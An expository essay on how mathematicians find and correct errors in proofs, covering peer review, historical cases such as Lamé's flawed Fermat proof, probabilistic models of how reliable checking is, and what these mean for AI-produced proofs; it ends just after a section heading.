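# How mathematicians catch and correct errors in proofs, and what this means for proofs made by AI

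## What is a proof, and how does a new one come to be accepted?

A mathematical proof is an argument meant to show that a statement follows from accepted assumptions, written so that others can check each step. Mathematicians call a statement a theorem once they have accepted a proof of it. Until then it is a conjecture, however much evidence supports it. Proofs can be wrong, and over several centuries mathematicians have developed customs for finding and dealing with the wrong ones. These customs mostly involve reading and using one another's work. In 2025 and 2026, mathematicians had to apply them to many proofs that AI systems had produced.

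The formula n² + n + 41 shows why examples are not enough to prove a general claim. For n = 0, 1 and 2 it gives 41, 43 and 47, which are all prime (no whole number divides them except 1 and themselves). It gives a prime for every n up to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41, so it is not prime.

Much longer runs of evidence can mislead too. Each whole number can be given a score, which is 0 if the square of a prime divides it, and otherwise +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured, from numerical evidence, that the sum of the scores of the numbers up to x never exceeds √x in absolute value. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985 (Brent, 2021, *Some instructive mathematical errors*).

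### Proofs, gaps and errors

A gap is a step in a proof that has no justification, whether or not the result is true. "Error" is a looser word. Brent uses it for false results, unjustified assumptions and gaps that need filling, though some of these are much more serious than others.

Sometimes the theorem itself is false, and no rewriting can repair its proof. In 2016 a refereed journal published Vassilev-Missana's identity linking sums over the primes to the Riemann zeta function, a central object of number theory. Brent calculated both sides at a single value and got about 1.2159 for one and 1.2230 for the other. Léo Agélas had already relied on the identity in a claimed proof of a much bigger result.

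In other cases the theorem is true but the proof is wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Nobody noticed the mistake in it for eleven years. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using some of Kempe's ideas.

Sometimes the argument is sound but the author has left steps out. Granville (2023), in *Accepted Proofs*, repeats the mathematician Thomas Hales's example of the first proposition in Euclid. To build an equilateral triangle on a given line, Euclid draws two circles, each passing through the other's centre, and takes a point where they cross. Euclid's axioms don't guarantee that the circles cross. Nobody doubts the construction, and later geometers supplied the missing assumption. Research papers normally omit steps too, because a paper that spelled out everything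 would be unreadable. But a harmless omission and a fatal gap can look the same on the page, since in both the author asserts something without arguing for it.

An ordinary written proof depends on what its readers already know. A formal proof is written in a logical language so exact that a program can check every step, back to the axioms, without relying on a reader's knowledge. People and AI systems write formal proofs in software called a proof assistant. Granville compares the formal style to a child who never stops asking "Why?", whereas the reader of an ordinary proof asks a reasonable number of times and then trusts the published literature.

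### From draft to accepted result

Mathematicians usually show a draft of a new result to a few colleagues, then present it in a talk. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, at the end of three lectures in Cambridge. Specialists could not check seven years of work in three hours, but they could judge whether the plan was plausible. Granville, who was at the conference, recalls that each step either looked feasible or came with a sketch of how to make it so. Wiles's record also helped, because mathematicians will provisionally believe a claim from someone with a strong reputation. Strangers can earn that belief too. When the little-known Yitang Zhang claimed a breakthrough on gaps between primes in 2013, experts hesitated to start on such a difficult manuscript, but quickly recognised its quality once they did.

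Next the author usually posts a preprint, a paper made public before any journal has reviewed it. Anyone can then read the argument and try to use it. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yildirim circulated a preprint on unusually small gaps between primes. They had written out the new part in detail but only sketched some technical lemmas (auxiliary results). Most people believed these lemmas because they resembled known ones. Granville and Kannan Soundararajan then pushed the method further and found that it gave infinitely many pairs of primes at most 16 apart. This was suspiciously close to the twin prime conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, so they traced their steps back to one lemma and found a counterexample to it. Goldston and Yildirim later worked with János Pintz to find a correct version of their argument.

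The author also submits the paper to a journal, whose editor asks one or more referees, experts in the subject, to judge whether it is correct, new and interesting. Nick Katz found the gap in Wiles's first proof while refereeing it. Journals decide independently, so one may accept a paper that another has rejected. The London Mathematical Society turned down a paper by Louis Mordell that became a classic after the Cambridge Philosophical Society accepted it. The author remains responsible for the argument even after publication. According to Granville, referees should make a serious effort to verify the details, but they do not guarantee the result.

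Proofs continue to be tested after publication. Granville writes that when a mistake comes out later, it is more often because somebody has applied the theorem and derived something false or implausible than because somebody has reread the proof more carefully. Acceptance therefore builds up over time. In 1739, David Hume wrote that a mathematician's confidence in a proof grows each time he runs over it, grows further when friends approve, and is perfected "by the universal assent and applauses of the learned world".

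### The norms, and one written version of them

Mathematicians expect an author to make the argument public and to answer objections from anyone. They also expect an author who cannot repair a proof to withdraw the claim.

Mathematicians give little credit to a claim without a public argument, even when a respected colleague makes it. In 1885 Thomas Stieltjes wrote to a colleague that he had proved a weaker form of the bound that Mertens later conjectured. This result would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. Stieltjes never published the proof, nobody found it in his papers after his death, and according to Brent most experts think the claim is false. An author may also have to withdraw a proof after a journal has accepted it. Hans Rademacher's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been accepted and scheduled for May 1945, but Carl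 Siegel found a flaw and Rademacher withdrew the paper at the last moment.

These expectations are mostly unwritten. One institution that had to write them down was the Clay Mathematics Institute, which in 2000 offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven famous problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) date from September 2018, and the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* page still gives them as the rules in force. Before the institute will consider a solution:

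- it must have appeared in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute;
- at least two years must have passed since then;
- it must have won general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide.

Nobody can submit a solution to the institute directly. To judge whether the mathematical community has accepted a proof, the institute may consider independent researchers' publications about it, conferences on it and awards. It must make this judgment before it may appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the problem, to examine the solution itself.

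The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules do not perfectly match ordinary mathematical practice. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, one of the seven prize problems, appeared only on a preprint server. The current rules allow for such cases, since the institute may relax its conditions on where a solution is published if experts advise that the solution is probably correct. However, the institute's deliberations are secret, and it does not have to explain why it rejects a solution. This is common for prizes but would be unacceptable in a mathematical argument.

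On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Two weeks later, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute acknowledged that it had devised the rules when formal verification was far less developed. But it stood by their principles, which it described as correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Under the current rules, a computer-checked proof must still be published, two years must pass, and mathematicians must accept it.

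### Lamé, Liouville and Kummer

An episode from 1847 shows the norms working at close range. Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. On 1 March 1847 Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy of Sciences that he had proved it. His starting point was a factorisation that works for every odd n:

xⁿ + yⁿ = (x + y)(x + ry)(x + r²y) … (x + rⁿ⁻¹y)

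Here r is a complex number, other than 1, whose nth power is 1 (for simplicity, take n to be prime). If x, y and z solve Fermat's equation, the product on the right equals zⁿ. Lamé removed any divisors that the factors had in common and argued that each remaining factor must be an nth power, apart from a multiplier that doesn't affect the argument. From this he derived a smaller solution of the same kind, then a smaller one still. Since such a sequence cannot go on forever, he concluded that the equation has no solution.

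The middle step is valid for ordinary whole numbers. If two of them have no common divisor above 1 and their product is a square, each is a square, as with 4 × 9 = 36. This follows from unique factorisation, which means that every whole number above 1 breaks into primes in exactly one way, apart from the order. Lamé was working in a larger number system that contained r. Joseph Liouville, whom Lamé had credited with suggesting the approach, spoke straight after him. According to MacTutor's *Fermat's last theorem*, Liouville doubted that unique factorisation held in that system.

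It can fail in quite simple systems. Take the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, positive, negative or zero. In this system

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

None of these four factors splits further, which can be proved using norms. The norm of a + b√−5 is a² + 5b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The four factors have norms 4, 9, 6 and 6, so splitting any of them without a factor of ±1 would require a number of norm 2 or 3, and a² + 5b² never equals 2 or 3. So 6 has two different factorisations. Lamé's middle step also fails here. The product (2 + √−5)(2 − √−5) equals 9 = 3², and its two factors have no common divisor, yet neither is a square, even after a change of sign.

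This left open whether the same thing happened in Lamé's own system. On 15 March Pierre Wantzel claimed to have proved unique factorisation there, but his argument covered only the smallest exponents. Liouville had meanwhile written to ask Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet in Berlin what he knew about it. Ernst Kummer answered from Breslau, in a letter that Liouville read to the Academy on 24 May. In *Extract from a letter from E. E. Kummer to Joseph Liouville*, Kummer reported that unique factorisation does not hold in general for these numbers, and added that Lamé's proof had other flaws.

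Kummer had noticed three years earlier, in 1844, that unique factorisation fails for the exponent 23, as *Dedekind's 1871 version of the theory of ideals* recounts. The printed version of Lamé's argument, *Mémoire sur la résolution, en nombres complexes, de l'équation Aⁿ+Bⁿ+Cⁿ=0*, makes a more cautious claim than the announcement and ends with 5, 11 and 23 as examples of exponents that the proof was supposed to cover. Liouville published the paper in his journal and reprinted Kummer's 1844 dissertation starting on the next page.

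Kummer had also found a way to restore the unique factorisation that Lamé had assumed. He introduced "ideal" numbers, extra factors that need not exist in the original system but obey the rules of divisibility. In the example with √−5, this amounts to writing 2 = P × P, 3 = Q × R, 1 + √−5 = P × Q and 1 − √−5 = P × R. Both factorisations of 6 then become P × P × Q × R. Richard Dedekind later generalised the idea and replaced Kummer's ideal numbers with "ideals", which are now a basic tool of algebra.

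Ideal numbers saved a good part of the proof. With them, the factors on the right of Lamé's equation are nth powers of ideal numbers, but the argument needs nth powers of actual numbers. It can get these if the prime n does not divide the class number, a whole number that measures how badly unique factorisation fails and equals 1 when it holds. Such primes are called "regular". Kummer proved Fermat's Last Theorem for all regular primes in 1847, and the only odd primes below 100 that are not regular are 37, 59 and 67. His proof therefore covers n = 23, where Lamé's theorem was true but his proof was wrong.

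Kummer had made the same false assumption himself. In 1844 he submitted a paper with a false result that would have implied unique factorisation, then withdrew it (Lemmermeyer, *Jacobi and Kummer's Ideal Numbers*). His replacement theory also contained a serious flaw, which went uncorrected for ten years (Edwards, 1975, *The background of Kummer's proof of Fermat's last theorem for regular primes*).

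## Why should checking by others make a proof more reliable?

Kummer refuted Lamé's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem less than three months after other mathematicians first heard it. But Kummer had earlier made the same false assumption himself. A theory of mathematical checking has to explain how people who all make mistakes can together produce more reliable results than any of them could alone.

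Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason* that the rules of mathematics are certain but people misapply them, so a careful person asks how often their own reasoning has succeeded before. Other people's approval raises confidence because of past experience with such approval, so the value of checking depends on how often checkers have been right. If mathematicians had regularly approved false proofs, their approval would be weak evidence that a proof is correct.

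Hume compared mathematicians with merchants, who arranged their accounts so that the structure gave them more security than the accountant's skill alone. He was presumably thinking of double-entry bookkeeping, where every sum appears twice and the totals must agree.

Hume then took the argument to an extreme. If I doubt my reasoning, I should also doubt my estimate of how reliable I am, and then doubt that doubt, with each step lowering my confidence until none remains. He did not think anybody could live by this conclusion. The argument is also flawed, because an estimate of one's own reliability can be too low as well as too high. Someone who thinks it equally likely that they are right 80% or 100% of the time can use 90%.

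### A proof as a message

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that proof depends on a social process. They were attacking a movement that took mathematics as its model and wanted to prove computer programs correct by long chains of formal logic. They replied that mathematicians don't work that way. A proof "is a message", they wrote, and people come to believe a theorem through what they do with the message after they receive it.

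After mathematicians accept a proof, they keep working with it in ways that can expose mistakes rereading would miss. They restate it in their own terms, and some find new proofs. A proof by another route does not depend on the step where the first author may have slipped. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a central theorem about primes. Others generalise the theorem, use it as a step in a larger proof or carry its method into another field. When Paul Cohen introduced a technique called forcing into set theory in the 1960s, hardly anyone understood it. Other mathematicians then reinterpreted it in algebraic terms and found it useful, and it became standard material for graduate students.

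Checking by others only helps with theorems that somebody cares about. De Millo and colleagues cite Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and add that most are ignored. If nobody has objected to a result, that may be because nobody has read it.

Their forecast that almost no theorem would ever receive a full formal proof has held up poorly. By 2017, teams had produced computer-checked proofs of major results, including the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack equal spheres. Lipton (2019) recounts in *A Polemical Overreach?* that when a textbook editor wanted to reprint the paper, one of the editor's colleagues complained of "polemical overreach". De Millo and Lipton returned to the subject in 2026. The original paper's description of how mathematicians come to believe theorems does not depend on the forecast.

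### Should mathematicians label speculation?

The social process of checking proofs works badly if people can't tell which claims have already passed through it. Jaffe and Quinn raised this worry in *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), when ideas from theoretical physics were entering mathematics without proofs. They welcomed speculation but wanted authors to label it by writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and preferably by putting a warning word in the title. They also wanted the author of a speculative paper to leave a major share of the credit to whoever supplies the proof.

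Jaffe had experienced this problem himself. In 1973 Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced a result about phase transitions in quantum field theory, which Jaffe was also trying to establish. No proof appeared. After two years Jaffe, James Glimm and Thomas Spencer returned to the question, and they eventually proved the result in two ways. A couple of years after that, Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement. An unproved claim can hold up a field because others gain little credit for proving a result that someone has already claimed, and they can't safely build on it without a proof.

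Jaffe and Quinn also argued that even a small number of serious errors in the literature would force everyone to spend far more time checking. This is plausible because a proof can rely on many earlier papers. If it relies on twenty, and each has an independent 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all twenty are sound is about 82%. If each has a 95% chance, that chance falls to about 36%.

One of their cautionary examples was William Thurston, who had announced a major theorem about the shapes of three-dimensional spaces but never published a complete proof. He replied in 1994, in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, that they had misunderstood where reliability comes from. As a graduate student he had been suspicious of results that everyone quoted and nobody proved, but when he asked about them, people could explain them or send him to someone who could. They also knew which published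 theorems were false. He concluded that the community held the knowledge and that "the written documents were not really primary". He thought people were poor at checking that a proof is formally correct, but good at sensing where an argument might be weak. He wanted authors to write more clearly so that weaknesses would be easier to see, and he did not want standards lowered.

Thurston's own theorem shows that this kind of checking requires readers who know the background. He had a complete argument in his head, but few topologists knew the geometry behind it, so others could hardly test the proof. He mailed notes to about 1,200 people, and seminars around the world worked through them. Readers told him that the notes were inspiring and that they had needed three weeks to work out the details of a single section.

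Both sides cited Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Thurston pointed out that experts had quickly come to believe it because of its high-level ideas. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, answered that the details were still inconclusive in December 1993, and that "the written documents really are primary". The experts were right about the plan, but Katz, checking the details, had found a gap that Wiles closed only later, with Richard Taylor's help.

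The two sides also had different readers in mind. A specialist at a leading department can ask the author, or ask someone who has, but a mathematician far from the main centres, or working fifty years later, usually has only the text.

### What makes a step wrong?

Shared understanding can be mistaken, so there has to be a standard to judge it against. Most mathematicians would say that a proof is correct if someone could, with enough work, expand it into a formal proof. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, calls this the standard view and almost an orthodoxy. Even De Millo and colleagues accept that this is what mathematicians mean when they call a theorem true.

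*Reliability of mathematical inference* (Avigad, 2020) summarises the philosopher Jody Azzouni's view that an ordinary proof "indicates" a formal one. On this view, mathematicians would reject a proof if they discovered that nobody could reproduce its reasoning formally, but they can know a theorem without being able to write out the formal version. Azzouni suggests that experts have "inference packages", familiar bundles of reasoning that let them take large steps safely. This would also explain why mathematicians agree so readily about which proofs are correct, although the proofs they read are nothing like formal ones.

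Critics doubt that a corresponding formal proof explains why an ordinary proof is reliable. Yehuda Rav, whom Avigad quotes, observes that a written proof usually states that a step follows and leaves the reader to work out why from the meaning of the terms. Larvor (2016), in *Why the naïve Derivation Recipe model cannot explain how mathematicians' proofs secure mathematical knowledge*, adds a logical objection. If an ordinary proof is a recipe for a formal one, it must convince the reader that the formal one exists. But that is itself a mathematical conclusion, so something else has to explain how the ordinary proof establishes it.

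Avigad defends the standard view by describing the habits that let mathematicians meet its formal standard. Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, replies that these observations do not undermine the critics' position, so both sides can accept the same description of what careful readers do. The formal standard defines what counts as an error, and the habits explain how people with limited time find one.

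### Why long proofs survive

A formal proof with one invalid step is not a proof at all, and this makes long proofs look hopeless. Suppose each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 2,000 steps of a proof are correct is

0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135, or about 13.5%.

On average such a proof contains two errors. *Epistemic Phase Transitions* (2020) points out that at this rate, any proof of more than about seven hundred steps is more likely than not to contain an error. Avigad considers a less careful reader, who misjudges one step in a hundred. That reader has a 37% chance of judging every step correctly in a proof of a hundred steps, and a chance of under 2% in a proof of four hundred.

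But 13.5% is the chance that the proof is right exactly as written. The theorem is more likely than that to be true, because many errors can be repaired. Avigad describes a common kind, in which an author states a lemma too broadly, leaving out a condition that holds everywhere the proof uses the lemma. The lemma is false as stated, but adding the missing condition repairs it. If, for illustration, 19 errors in 20 are repairable, then fatal errors occur once in 20,000 steps, and a proof of 2,000 steps has about a 90% chance of containing none.

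David Hilbert's collected papers suggest that even work full of mistakes can often be repaired. Gwern, in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, repeats Gian-Carlo Rota's account of how the editors hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct the papers before publication. Over three years she fixed every mistake without major changes to the theorems, except in one late paper that claimed to settle the continuum hypothesis, a famous problem about infinite sets. This is only one anecdote, and Hilbert was an exceptional mathematician. Granville attributes such repairs to the plan of a proof, which can hold up even when individual steps fail, but he also discusses accepted proofs that turned out to be fundamentally wrong.

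Mathematicians also write in ways that make errors easier to find. They divide a proof into lemmas, so that a reader can check each one separately and an error in one need not invalidate the rest. They tend to state lemmas in the strongest form they can, which increases the risk of error but gives readers more chances to find a counterexample.

Readers can compare an argument with one they know. Whole numbers factor uniquely because one can always divide and leave a remainder smaller than the divisor. With a suitable measure of size, the same division property holds for the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + b√−1 with a and b whole. Someone who knows the proof for whole numbers only needs to check that this property still holds. It fails for the numbers a + b√−5. Liouville made the same kind of comparison when he questioned Lamé's proof.

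A reader can also test a proof against known examples. Suppose a proof about rearrangements uses the rule (ab)² = a²b², which is true for ordinary numbers. Take three cards, and let a swap the first two positions and b swap the last two. Doing either swap twice changes nothing, so a²b² leaves the cards in order. But doing a and then b turns 123 into 231, and doing the pair again gives 312, so (ab)² changes the order. The rule fails, and the reader has found the error without following the rest of the proof.

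Finally, several independent arguments may support the same theorem. Avigad notes that if each of three such arguments has a 25% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is only 1 in 64. De Millo and colleagues describe a case where an independent proof helped. An American and a Japanese group obtained contradictory results about the same topological object, called a homotopy group. At least one of their proofs had to be wrong, but when the groups exchanged them, neither could find a mistake in the other's work, though each had every reason to. A third group then found another proof that supported the American result, which suggested that the error was probably in the Japanese proof.

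### How much can three readers add?

Now take a claim that starts with only a 1% chance of being right, such as an unknown author's solution to a famous problem. Suppose that a reader finds an error 90% of the time when there is one, and never objects to a correct proof. Of 10,000 such claims, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. One reader catches 8,910 of the wrong ones and misses 990. Among the claims that pass, the share that are right is

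100 / (100 + 990) ≈ 9%.

If a second reader misses errors independently of the first, 99 wrong claims remain, and the share of remaining claims that are correct rises to 50%. A third such reader leaves about 10 wrong claims, and the share rises to 91%. Each reader who accepts a claim multiplies the odds that it is correct by ten, so a very doubtful claim can become fairly safe once a few good readers have accepted it.

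The probability that a proof is correct before anyone checks it matters as much as the readers. If an author's claims of this kind are right half the time, a single reading that finds no error raises the probability to 91%, so it is reasonable to take reputation into account. Mathematicians also judge proofs by appearance. According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), authors without good intuition usually produce proofs with enough superficial faults to make readers suspicious before they check anything. But the absence of such faults is weak evidence that a proof is correct, since Granville observes that most papers with important mistakes are coherently written. If a person or an AI system can produce polished proofs whether or not they are right, readers lose this early warning and have to start from a lower probability.

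The calculation also depends heavily on the readers being independent. Suppose each reader still catches 90% of errors, but half of the errors that a reader misses are ones that nobody in the field can see. Those 495 wrong claims survive however many people read them. Or suppose there is no shared blind spot, but every reader after the first really checks only half the time and otherwise approves because the first reader did. The chance that the claim is right then becomes:

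| Readers who found nothing | Independent readers | Shared blind spot | Later readers often defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 91% | 17% | 25% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 17% | 52% |

Extra readers still help when they defer to other people's judgment, though slowly. But if the readers all share a blind spot, adding more of them soon stops helping at all, and the proof needs a different kind of test, such as a calculation, a new proof of the same result or a reader from another field.

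Isaac Newton left an example of a blind spot. Gwern reports that Newton gave two proofs of his answer to a problem in probability. One listed the cases and was correct. The other was more abstract and completely wrong, but readers missed the error for more than 250 years. The answer was right, so nobody who used it would have run into trouble. The correct proof meant that the answer was still proved, but it probably also helped to hide the error in the other proof.

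### Checking without trusting the author

Readers are more likely to defer to an author when they have to take the author's word for something. Easwaran (2008), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, argues that mathematicians want proofs to be "transferable", so that an expert can become convinced just by considering the steps. This would explain why mathematicians don't accept some very strong evidence as proof.

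Easwaran's main example is a test for whether a large number is prime. The tester picks smaller numbers at random and does a quick calculation with each. If the large number is not prime, at least three quarters of the possible choices will reveal it, so the probability that it passes ten tests is less than one in a million. The tests are independent, unlike checks by human readers, because the tester chose the numbers at random. But someone who reads the results later can't tell how the numbers were chosen, and a dishonest author could have listed only ones that reveal nothing. The reader therefore has to trust the tester, even though the tester may be almost certain of the answer.

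Transferability is thus a virtue only for a community, since a mathematician working alone would have no use for it. Don Fallis had argued that mathematicians have no good reason to reject such tests. In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, he replied that the community's goals do matter, but that transferability does not explain why mathematicians reject these tests completely. Even if Fallis is right, transferability lets a reader judge a proof without relying on the author.

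Published proofs often don't get thorough checking by others. Frans and Kosolosky (2014), in *Mathematical Proofs in Practice*, consider it naive to assume that somebody will catch an error just because anyone can read the paper. They draw on Fallis's idea of a "universally untraversed" gap, a step that neither the author nor any reader has checked. Fallis admits that undeniable examples are hard to find, which is not surprising, since a reader who looks closely enough to identify such a gap may well fill it. Frans and Kosolosky also quote the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson, who writes that for proofs that run to hundreds of pages, and that nobody has the time or energy to complete in detail, "we rely on the judgment of the bosses in the field".

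## What do referees and readers do when they check a proof?

In the same opinion piece, Nathanson complained that most papers in most refereed journals get no real refereeing. He said the supposed referee reads the introduction, glances at the proofs and recommends publication if everything seems fine. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, quote this complaint and report a survey of 27 journal editors, of whom 13 replied. Of the 11 who answered a question about how much a referee should check, six wanted referees to check all the proofs in detail and five wanted them to check some. One of the six added that, realistically, he or she was happy with a referee who checked some. On average, the editors thought that 52.3% of referees did a good job of checking correctness. The average was 61.3% among editors of top journals and 42.5% among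 editors of mid-level ones. These are rough impressions from very few people, but even the editors of leading journals did not think they could count on a thorough check.

*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers, and on 100 referees' reports on correctness. The editors came mostly from higher-ranking journals, and many also described their own refereeing. The interviews are evidence of what mathematicians say they do, which may differ from what they actually do.

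### How a referee spends the time

At top journals, a senior mathematician often first gives a quick opinion on whether the result is important. If that opinion is favourable, the editor asks somebody else, often younger, to check the proofs. Usually only one person does this, because it takes so long. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said they spent eight to ten hours on an average paper, but one had often spent 50 hours, and another had once done nothing else for about six weeks.

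Many of the mathematicians interviewed said they would not read a paper line by line. They look for the main structure of the argument, and may never check a step they could carry out themselves with familiar techniques. They spend their time on the steps they have no idea how to do. One interviewee would open a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing from previous work on the problem that the difficulty had to be there. Another, who had recently refereed a 34-page paper, found the first part excellent and "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible".

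Referees also take the author into account, since most mathematics journals tell them who wrote the paper. They trust experts more within their own area than outside it, and they check newcomers and authors with a record of sloppy papers more carefully. Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and Keith Weber surveyed 54 mathematicians and, according to Greiffenhagen, found that they differed over whether they checked every detail and whether they trusted certain authors. Relying on reputation saves time, but every reader may skip the same plausible step if the author is famous.

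Referees rarely find a mistake that destroys a result. More often they find a step that they can't follow, and they can't always tell whose fault that is. Frans and Kosolosky explain how Don Fallis classifies such gaps by what the author has done:

- In an enthymematic gap, the author has worked out the details and left them out, for example to save space.
- In an untraversed gap, the author has never directly checked that the step follows.
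- In an inferential gap, the reasoning that the author has in mind is not a proof at all.

When a referee asks about a step, the author has to go through it, perhaps for the first time. Authors can usually supply the missing argument, though this sometimes requires changes elsewhere in the paper, and occasionally they have to withdraw the paper. The referee can also be confused. One of the reports that Greiffenhagen collected came from a referee who, on a second reading, could no longer see why they had objected to a proof.

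### Ways of finding a mistake

Suppose an author wants to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. The author imitates Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The author assumes that there are only finitely many primes of this kind, lists them all, and lets N be 4 times their product, plus 1. N leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so, the author claims, it has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. But no prime on the list divides N, so this factor is missing from the list, which contradicts the assumption that the list was complete.

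The quickest way to test the claim about prime factors is to try small cases. If the list contained only 5, then N would be 4 × 5 + 1 = 21 = 3 × 7, and both 3 and 7 leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, so the claim is false. A smaller counterexample is 9 = 3 × 3.

A reader might also recognise the argument from a valid proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. That proof takes a finite list of such primes, multiplies them together, multiplies the result by 4 and subtracts 1. The new number leaves remainder 3, so it must have a prime factor that does too, because a product of numbers that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1. The reader then checks whether the same reasoning works for primes that leave remainder 1. It doesn't, because a number that leaves remainder 1 can be the product of two primes that leave remainder 3.

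The theorem about remainder 1 is still true, and a referee could suggest repairing the proof by making N the square of twice the product, plus 1, instead. By a standard result, all prime factors of this new N leave remainder 1. With only 5 on the list, N is 10² + 1 = 101, which is a prime that leaves remainder 1.

Referees also ask what else an argument would prove. Greiffenhagen's interviewees became suspicious when a result seemed too strong, or when the author's techniques seemed too weak to reach it. Suppose a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem never uses the condition that n is greater than 2. It would also show that x² + y² = z² has no solution in positive whole numbers, but 3² + 4² = 5². The reader knows the proof is wrong before finding the bad step, and can look for that step by following the case n = 2 through the argument.

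For a well-known problem, experts first check the step where earlier attempts failed. After 1847, a reader of a new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem along Lamé's lines would have gone straight to the step that assumed unique factorisation. The writing can also give clues about where to look. One interviewee would want to check every word wherever the author suddenly became less careful or gave less detail.

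Line Edslev Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians about refereeing. According to Greiffenhagen, she found that they often compared a paper's results with what they already knew, and typically checked in detail only the results that looked surprising or suspicious. This is an efficient way to find false theorems, but it can easily miss a wrong proof of an unsurprising theorem.

The most demanding method is to prove the result independently. Geist and colleagues mention an American set theorist who teaches graduate students to read the statement of a theorem, cover the proof and try to prove it themselves. A reader who does this is less likely to repeat the author's mistake, and learns where the difficulty is. But proving the theorem independently doesn't check the author's proof. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that older referees who can see how to prove a lemma tend not to read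 the proof in the paper. The lemma is then probably true, but the printed proof could still be wrong.

### Watching mathematicians read

Weber observed eight mathematicians as they judged short proofs and talked through their reasoning. Inglis and Alcock report in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* that, of the four proofs taken from an earlier study of students, all eight agreed about two, one person dissented on the third, and two dissented on the fourth. The mathematicians sometimes accepted a step that lacked a justification after trying examples, although examples can't prove a general claim.

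Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University. Each participant read six short proofs on a screen, took as long as they liked, and judged each one valid or invalid. One proof contained the false claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. All the mathematicians rejected this proof, but only 55% of the undergraduates did. The mathematicians also reliably rejected the two other proofs that had clear mistakes.

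The 12 mathematicians disagreed about the rest of the proofs. Five rejected a proof that the student study had classified as correct. The group split six to six on another proof, which involved the number e and logarithms. Some complaints were about style, but others were mathematical. One mathematician wanted to know how the author was defining e and the logarithm, since whether a step needs proof can depend on which definition comes first. Another thought the proof was probably valid but concealed many assumptions.

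Some of the mathematicians may have noticed problems that others missed, or they may have had different standards for how much an author can leave out. The second explanation fits better with their agreement about the clear mistakes. A larger study by Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock in 2013 also found that mathematicians disagree about which gaps are acceptable, even in fairly simple arguments. A model of proof checking should therefore allow for competent readers who object to a correct proof. An author may have to satisfy a referee who wants more detail than most people would.

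The mathematicians' eyes moved between lines 78.8 times per proof on average, compared with 53.3 times for the undergraduates. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. In the proof with the false claim about remainders, which Inglis and Alcock analysed in more detail, the mathematicians went back and forth especially often where one line was supposed to follow from another, probably looking for reasons the author had not written down. The undergraduates spent 55% of their time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians, and so gave relatively less attention to the words that express most of the logic.

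The experiment also cast doubt on what mathematicians say about their reading. Several of Weber's participants had said they first read through a proof quickly to get the big picture. In the eye-tracking study, the mathematicians were, on average, halfway through their reading time before they looked at the last line. One participant said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements showed that she had not.

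Later experiments make it less likely that the lack of skimming was due to the proofs being too short to need an overview, or to people reading differently when they want to understand a proof rather than judge it. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, asked people to check one proof and understand another, and found negligible differences in how they read. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, tracked experts reading entire research papers and again found no evidence of skimming. Mathematicians may not know exactly how they read, so the interviews with referees should be treated with caution too. Still, a referee who doesn't skim at the start can read selectively later, so the experiments do not contradict the accounts of skipping plausible steps.

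We can't use experiments on short proofs to estimate how often referees miss errors in research papers. Someone judging half a page can examine every step within minutes, has no famous author to trust and does not depend on a chain of earlier papers. The experiments show that experts can disagree about a proof even under these simpler conditions, and that they agree more often that a step is false than that an omission is harmless.

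### What a favourable report certifies

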